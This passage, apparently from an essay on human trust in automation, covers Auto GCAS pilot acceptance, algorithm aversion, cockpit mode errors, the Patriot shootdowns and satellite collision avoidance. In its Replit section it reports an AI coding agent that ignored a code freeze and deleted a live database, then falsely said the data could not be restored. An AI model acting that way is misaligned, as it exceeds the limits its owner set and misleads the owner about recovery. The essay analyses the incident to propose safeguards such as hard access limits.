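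Niedober and colleagues report that one equation could approximate the results. Pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just clear the ground. At 600 miles per hour, an aircraft covers about 400 metres in that time. Engineers call these 1.5 seconds the *nuisance budget*, and the system's margin for errors has to fit inside it. A more accurate map helps with acceptance as well as safety, because the system can wait longer before intervening.

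The recovery also has to be forceful, because a gentle pull-up would have to start earlier, and a pilot could reasonably think there had been time for a sharper manoeuvre. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed Martin test pilot, told Aviation Today in 2018 that an alert pilot would have reacted by the 1.5-second point, so the system can assume that one who hasn't is in trouble.

Niedober and colleagues use the same limit to argue that any warning system would produce nuisance warnings. Pilots need at least 2 seconds after a warning to reliably begin a recovery, so the warning would have to come before the 1.5-second limit, when they would still consider it unnecessary. They conclude that the designers had to remove the pilot's reaction time by automating the recovery.

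This argument has a gap because the flight tests measured how early pilots would accept a recovery, and pilots might tolerate an early warning tone more readily than giving up control of the aircraft. The accident record is more convincing. A Pentagon business case from 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes in fighter and attack aircraft hadn't changed, despite numerous ground-warning systems.

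The evidence that the designers removed nuisance activations comes mainly from pilots' opinions. Koltai, Ho and colleagues interviewed and surveyed 15 test pilots for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, and the pilots said that the system didn't act sooner than they would have. A count of unwanted activations per 1,000 flight hours in ordinary service would be stronger evidence.

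### What pilots and engineers thought

Most of the test pilots surveyed by Koltai and colleagues said they would be comfortable with a high level of automation in Auto GCAS, even though the system takes the controls away from them. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, 64% chose level seven, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the person. In the companion study by Niedober and colleagues, 80% of 15 engineers chose the same level.

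The pilots with the least experience of the system gave the lowest ratings. Most pilots said they trusted it too little at first and came to trust it more as they used it, though they remained slightly sceptical. This fits the case for gradual introduction, but all of these pilots had worked on the system or tested it, which the researchers warn may have made the results too positive.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to the test pilots. The pilots also trusted the system because it had worked reliably in tests and because they knew the manoeuvre from their own training. Koltai and colleagues add that pilots were more willing to trust new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did.

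Some people in the Air Force also resisted the system, believing that these crashes "weed out the weak" and that good pilots didn't need help. Several test pilots said it was useful for their colleagues but didn't mention any benefit to themselves. Crashes of aircraft without the system also led to rumours that it didn't work. Supporters promoted it as an improvement in combat as well as safety, because the Air Force tended to prioritise funding for combat systems.

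Operational F-16 pilots, who hadn't helped to develop the system, also generally liked it and trusted it appropriately. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed them during the system's first year of field study for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. The pilots also reported that an activation didn't damage their reputation, which matters because a pilot who expected ridicule might switch the system off.

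Only about 12% of pilots in a survey of operational F-16 units had experienced an activation, so most were judging the system by what they had heard or read. *Examination of factors related to pilot acceptance behaviors*, which analysed answers from 142 F-16 pilots, found only a medium-sized link between how easy they thought the system was to use and how useful they thought it was. This is unsurprising, because the pilot doesn't have to do anything until the system takes over.

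*Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) quotes Mark Ruddell of the Air Force Safety Center as saying that pilots had gone from disliking the idea of a computer flying their aircraft to thinking of friends it might have saved. Ruddell had campaigned for the system, but his account agrees with the interviews.

### How many people it has saved

NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) gives the most recent count of pilots and aircraft saved by Auto GCAS, from 2 December 2026. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division told a conference that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014. Lockheed Martin's undated web page has the same figures, so the count may be out of date.

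Other counts differ because people disagree about what would have happened without the system. Cremedas reports that in 2022 the Air Force Safety Center credited it with saving 15 people, including three F-22 pilots. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin accepted only one of those three cases.

In the accepted case, from June 2020, a disoriented pilot had rolled the aircraft partly upside down and was diving at about 600 miles per hour. The software pulled the aircraft out of the dive about 2,600 feet above the ground. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alarm and the pilot recovered by hand. The Safety Center counted this as a save because the pilot probably wouldn't have noticed the danger otherwise. So a warning can sometimes be enough, but it wouldn't have helped an unconscious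 pilot.

The FAA VAIL Project says that F-16s have had no accidents of this kind in the more than eight years since the system was installed. That is encouraging, but Popular Science reports that only about two-thirds of the Air Force's F-16s had the system, so the claim presumably covers only those.

Israel is about to install the system in its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will install it in two aircraft types.

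Airliner makers were much less interested when Aviation Today asked them in 2018. Boeing said no customers had requested such a system, retraining pilots would be expensive, and its pilots should stay in full control during these manoeuvres. Airliners also can't climb as steeply as fighters, so the FAA VAIL Project's design for slower aircraft has to choose between climbing straight ahead, left or right. Success with fighter pilots therefore doesn't settle whether an airline should adopt such a system.

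### Why people reject algorithms that do better than they do

Laboratory experiments help explain why operators may refuse a good system. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants had to choose whether to rely on a person's forecasts or a statistical model's, and could earn more for accurate forecasts.

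In experiments, people who had seen a forecasting model at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform a person. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. This is awkward for a company that introduces automation openly, because a silent run or an advice stage will show operators every error. Showing the operators' own error rate next to the system's would make the comparison fair, but the experiments suggest this may not be enough.

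The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' scores on a mathematics test and could use a model that was imperfect but more accurate than most of them. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could make limited changes.

In a second experiment, the amount of control people had over the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose to use it. About 70% chose the model whether they could change its forecasts by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentile points, compared with just under half of those who couldn't change them at all. People who could make changes also earned more on average, because more of them used the model.

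Gubaydullina and colleagues repeated this test in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process and Their Impact on Algorithm Aversion* (2022). They confirmed that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could slightly change its output. Letting people influence what went into the algorithm had much less effect. A company that asks operators for their views during design may therefore gain less acceptance than one that lets them adjust the output.

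The original finding about mistakes also has some support. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) found that after bad advice, people cut their reliance on a computer more than their reliance on a human adviser. But people don't dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment. Experienced forecasters also relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

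Operators are usually experienced and compare a system with their own judgment, so they are more like the groups that resisted. But those studies mostly used short forecasting tasks with small rewards. An operator who works with a system for a year has far more chance to learn what it does well, as the F-16 pilots did.

### Accepting a system that doesn't deserve it

High acceptance doesn't show that a system is good. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot in the apparent emergency, although half had just seen it guide people badly.

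The remedy from the forecasting experiments carries a similar risk. If moving a forecast by two points makes people feel better about using a model, it could do the same for a bad model. Giving operators this control is worthwhile when they have information the system lacks, or when they can use it to prevent harm. A company shouldn't add a nearly useless control just to win operators' agreement.

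Good systems can also encourage people to take more risks. Three of the 15 test pilots in the study by Koltai and colleagues said that Auto GCAS would change how pilots fly, and one admitted to being more comfortable flying low. The concern is mainly about two arrow-shaped marks, called chevrons, which move towards each other on the pilot's display as the recovery approaches. They help pilots anticipate the system and trust it, but pilots could also use them to judge how much closer to the ground they can fly.

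Test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Those who tested the system during development generally wanted them off, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Ho and colleagues later found that the chevrons could change how operational pilots fly as well. Koltai and colleagues suggest a simulator experiment in which only some pilots see the chevrons, to compare how low the two groups fly. This would measure the risk directly, unlike asking pilots whether they like the display.

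Companies can separate acceptance from warranted trust by testing operators on cases where the system is right and cases where it's wrong. Suppose that a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and that a training course changes how operators respond:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 760 of 950 (80%) | 912 of 950 (96%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
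| All outputs accepted | 78% | 95% |

After the course, operators let through twice as many errors and are worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A manager who looked only at the last row would miss this and call the course a success. Operators also make 152 fewer needless rejections, so the course is worthwhile only if an extra error costs less than 7.6 times as much as a needless rejection.

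## Preventing surprise

Even an operator who trusts a system exactly as much as it deserves may not know what it will do next. Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, who studied airline cockpits, used the term *automation surprise* for cases where a system acts, or fails to act, in a way the people around it didn't expect. Those people may be its operators, outsiders operating in the same orbit, or owners who thought they had told it what not to do.

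### How a cockpit surprises its pilots

An airliner's flight management system can fly most of a route by itself. It has several modes, which are settings that determine how it responds to an instruction. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, a pilot can select a mode that climbs at a chosen rate. If that rate is too steep for the aircraft to keep a safe speed, the system switches to a different climb mode that protects the speed, without any input from the pilot. A pilot who misses the change may then make a *mode error*, an action that suits one mode while the system is in another.

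Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that surprises are most likely when the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the person has gaps in their understanding of how it works, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Flight crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for instance when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

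An earlier experiment measured these gaps. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft and six had nearly finished training for it. The researchers planted awkward events in the flight and asked questions during quiet stretches. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine jobs such as changing the route, but unusual situations went much worse:

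| Task | Pilots who got it right, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict both main mode indications during the takeoff run | 5 |
| Give the height at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |

The first of these is a good example of a hidden mode. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward to takeoff power. If a pilot who is trying to stop pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnect step, and one of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure.

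The researchers also cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, which made its indicator vanish from the display. People are bad at noticing that something is missing, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

Sarter and Woods chose these situations because their earlier research suggested pilots would struggle with them, so the scores don't show how often pilots go wrong on ordinary flights. The pilots also only described the aborted takeoff. If they had performed it, some might have felt the levers move and reacted. But experience made a major difference on only three tasks, and one pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." To find these gaps, a company therefore has to put its operators in situations that test their understanding of the system, rather than ask them whether they understand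 it.

### Operators: the Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard.

The batteries also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Any remedy has to preserve most of that protection.

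The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The classification criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land.

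The battery challenged the Tornado to identify itself. Military aircraft carry equipment that automatically answers such challenges with a code, but the Tornado's didn't reply, probably because its power supply had failed. That kind of failure might not trigger a cockpit warning, so the aircrew didn't know. The battery couldn't try the second, simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wider picture of the airspace.

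The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and by the ministry's account they launched the missile themselves. Having people in the loop didn't help, because they had no information that the computer lacked. They had also learned in training to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

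Commanders responded by trying to add a human decision. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by the psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's work on the shootdowns, explains how this contributed to the second one. Batteries stayed in automatic mode, but their launchers went on standby so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that they should prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's own seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18.

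This was a mode error, and the new safeguard had made it possible. An order that sounded like a preparation was now also the decision to fire. The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A person in the loop might well have helped if the system had prompted for a decision to fire and shown what would happen next.

The low error rate per flight helps explain why crews trusted the computer so much. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 flights. But there were only nine real missile engagements, so the mistakes made up 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%. An operator should judge the system by the 18% figure, because the thousands of aircraft it correctly ignored are no longer relevant once it proposes a shot.

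The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley is more sceptical, because he shares Bainbridge's doubts about how well people monitor machines and thinks an undertrained crew leaves the machine in charge regardless of the rules. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

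### Outsiders: satellites that move by themselves

In late August 2019, US tracking data showed that Aeolus, a European Space Agency (ESA) satellite that measures wind, might hit one of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites on 2 September. ESA contacted SpaceX on 28 August, and SpaceX replied within a day that it didn't plan to move its satellite. The next evening the estimated risk passed 1 in 10,000, ESA's threshold for action. By Sunday it was about 1 in 1,000, so ESA sent commands to raise Aeolus by 350 metres, and on Monday morning the satellite fired its thrusters half an orbit before the predicted encounter (ESA, 2019).

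SpaceX's estimate of the risk was only about 1 in 50,000 when it made its decision. According to The Space Review, SpaceX said a bug in its paging system then stopped the person on call from seeing ESA's messages that the risk had increased. The company said the two sides would otherwise have agreed which satellite should move.

People controlled both satellites in this episode and had several days to decide, but one side never saw a message it needed. Adding another person to approve the manoeuvre wouldn't have fixed the pager. SpaceX's earlier reply did help, because it let ESA plan its move knowing that the Starlink satellite would stay on course. If that satellite had also climbed 350 metres, the manoeuvre would have achieved nothing.

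Automatic avoidance makes it harder for other operators to know what a satellite will do. In 2021 OneWeb, a rival satellite company, wanted to move one of its satellites away from a Starlink satellite that could dodge by itself. It asked SpaceX to switch off the automatic system first, and SpaceX did, according to SpaceNews. The satellites passed more than a kilometre apart, and SpaceX said the risk had become insignificant before OneWeb moved. The companies disagreed in public about how close the satellites had come to colliding. OneWeb's Chris McLaughlin, quoted in The Independent's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX ‘close call’ crash suddenly becomes much more mysterious*, raised a problem that exists whichever company was right. He said an operator can't just announce that it has an automated system, because others won't understand what that system is trying to do.

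The volume has since grown far beyond what people could settle by email. SpaceX (2026) told the US communications regulator that its satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about one every 76 seconds. The total for the past year was more than three times that for 2024, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, a Space.com report. The long-term growth partly reflects greater caution, as well as more crowded orbits. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, the journalist Peter de Selding pointed out that SpaceX had lowered the collision risk at which its satellites move to 3 in 10 million, about 330 times below the usual industry threshold. Such a low threshold would hardly be practical if a person had to plan every manoeuvre.

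### Who gives way in orbit

The simplest way to prevent two satellites from dodging into each other is to agree beforehand which one will move. Under a 2021 agreement with SpaceX, NASA's spacecraft stays on its planned course while the Starlink satellite moves out of the way, unless SpaceX tells NASA otherwise. People at NASA then don't need to know how Starlink's software works, only that it plans for NASA's spacecraft to stay on course.

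Voluntary rules from the Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, extend this idea. According to SpaceNews, if one satellite has automated avoidance and the other can manoeuvre but not automatically, the automated one gives way. This rule does not cover encounters between two automated satellites, which may need special coordination and will become more common as other companies automate.

SpaceX sometimes divides the responsibility by time instead. The operator of a satellite passing through Starlink's orbits has the first chance to move it, and SpaceX takes over as the encounter approaches. This protects both satellites if the operator does nothing, but both sides have to know exactly when SpaceX takes over.

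All these arrangements depend on operators publishing where their satellites are going, and many don't. SpaceX complains that some operators share no trajectories for long periods, announce manoeuvres too late for anyone to check, or publish physically impossible paths. It says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither trajectories nor contact details. SpaceX has a commercial interest in stricter rules for its competitors, but the problem is widely recognised. A NASA paper, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, found no broadly agreed rules for responding to collision warnings, and the law firm CMS's *Navigating the Orbital Superhighway* (2026) says there is still no legal framework for collisions.

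### Owners: the deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it then ran a command that deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and it restored the data.

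The agent also wrote that it had panicked. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of its actions whether or not it is true.

Lemkin did not know that only the wording of his instruction protected the live data from the agent. The agent still had the access it needed to delete everything. He had no time to intervene because the command took effect before he knew about it.

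A person in the loop might well have prevented the deletion. If Replit had shown Lemkin the command and waited for his approval, he could have taken as long as he liked to decide, and he had good reason to refuse any change because he had just ordered a freeze. But most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command, so an approval prompt would have been a poor substitute for taking away the agent's access.

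Incident reports from 2026 show that the problem isn't limited to one product. An agent can also surprise its user by misreading what the user wants, as in the cases Anthropic published in March. Stating the limits more clearly should help prevent such misreadings, but it wouldn't have helped Lemkin, whose agent broke a clear instruction.

### Fewer modes, and orders that mean one thing

Designers can reduce mode errors by having fewer modes, but what an order does in each mode also matters. Patriot had only two main operating modes, far fewer than an airliner, yet the same order was harmless in one and lethal in the other. If firing had always required a separate order, the officer's instruction would have readied the launcher without firing it, as intended. This change wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down wasn't confused about the mode.

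In orbit, a fixed rule about which satellite moves also prevents surprise, because outsiders can predict what a satellite will do without knowing its internal state. OneWeb made one encounter predictable by asking for Starlink's automatic avoidance to be switched off, but companies can't arrange this by telephone thousands of times a day.

After the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan but not change anything. This would have protected Lemkin if he had used it. But a user who wrongly believes the mode is on may be less careful than before. The screen should therefore always show the current mode, and the platform should enforce the planning mode by refusing changes.

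### Announcing the next action

A system can prevent many surprises by showing what it is about to do, which is more useful than showing its current state. A pilot needs to know that the thrust levers will move forward again, and the Patriot officer needed to know that the next order would launch a missile at a particular track.

This measure suits satellites best, because the recipient can be another computer. NASA tested the idea with SpaceX in its Starling 1.5 experiment. Operators submit their planned trajectories to a screening service, which quickly reports any close approaches, and one operator accepts responsibility for moving. In the test, a Starling satellite took that responsibility, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself.

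But announcements can fail silently. The Tornado's identification equipment was meant to signal that the aircraft was friendly, and when it stopped working, the Patriot crew took the missing signal as a sign of an enemy. ESA's warnings went unread, and the pilots in the simulator overlooked an indicator that had disappeared. A sender therefore needs confirmation that the message arrived, and a missing signal should set off its own alarm. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended both for the Tornado, with a test challenge and reply after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

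An announcement written by the agent may also be inaccurate. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, so it might also be wrong about what a command would do. The announcement should come from the software that runs the command and can identify which database it will change.

### Limits that the system can't cross

At Replit, the strongest protection would have been a hard limit. If the agent's account can't write to the live database, the agent can't damage the data there, even if it misreads an instruction or loses track of it in a long conversation. Masad also promised such a limit, by automatically separating the development database from the live one.

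Narrower limits would probably have saved the Tornado too. The British inquiry wanted the missile criteria to be much tighter and based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have. But a real missile with an unusual flight path might not match tighter criteria. They also wouldn't have saved the F-18, which was lost because of a false track of a different kind of missile. Keeping the launchers on standby was a hard limit, but a single ambiguous order removed it, so the strength of a limit also depends on the procedure for lifting it.

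Hard limits are less useful for satellites. A company can make a satellite's position easier to predict by capping how far it moves, but the satellite must still be able to move far enough to avoid a collision.

### Undoing the action, or stopping safely

Lemkin got his data back because the deletion was reversible. If he had believed the agent's false claim that it was irreversible, he might not have tried to restore the data. Owners should practise restoring their data before they need to, so that they don't have to rely on what an agent tells them.

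A Patriot launch is technically reversible too, because an operator can abort the missile in flight. In the F-18 case, the Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight, because the crew had no idea they had fired at an aircraft. The launch was therefore hardly reversible in practice. Satellite operators usually have more time, and dividing responsibility by time uses it well, because a late manoeuvre can correct an early one that failed.

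An uncertain system should ideally stop in a safe state, but not every system has one. A coding agent can nearly always stop and leave things as they are. If Replit's agent had stopped, the worst result would have been a delay. A satellite can't stop, but it can hold its published course while the other satellite moves, which is safe only if both sides have agreed to it. For Patriot, holding fire was right for both friendly aircraft but could be disastrous if a real missile were seconds away. The best compromise is to use all the time the threat allows before firing, which the crew that shot down the Tornado didn't do.

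### When notices become the workload

Every notice or question takes some of the attention that automation was supposed to free. In San Francisco, robotaxis asked people to confirm dark traffic lights as a precaution, and the requests helped bring traffic to a halt. Woods and Sarter explain that when a situation speeds up or becomes more unusual, people have to monitor and communicate more, and that is also when the machine sends the most notices and questions. A designer who tests the notices on an ordinary day will therefore underestimate the load on people.

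If a system changes mode 200 times in a shift and each notice takes 10 seconds to read, reading them all would take the operator 33 minutes, and most operators would soon stop. If only 20 of those changes happen without anyone requesting them, reading notices for just those 20 would take a little over three minutes. This filter follows from the cockpit research, since people are most likely to miss changes that nobody requested.

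It would have failed for the F-18, though, because the missile launched after a person gave an order. The system should also give notice whenever an order will have an effect that nobody can undo. These notices should be rare, or people will treat them like any other prompt.

Sending notices to machines avoids much of this effort. A controller at another company who spent 10 seconds on each of Starlink's roughly 1,100 daily manoeuvres would need more than three hours a day. Software can compare the published trajectories and alert the controller only when one matters. SpaceX says it coordinated with other operators only hundreds of times in the six months when its satellites made those 207,152 manoeuvres. But a filter that hides the wrong message leaves people as uninformed as the SpaceX employee whose pager failed, so someone should regularly send a test warning through it and check that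 it reaches a person.

The tests of coding agents with stated limits showed that questions disrupt a task less at the start than in the middle. Patriot's commanders could likewise have matched the missile criteria to Iraq's weapons before the war, when they had weeks to think about it instead of the one minute the crew later had.
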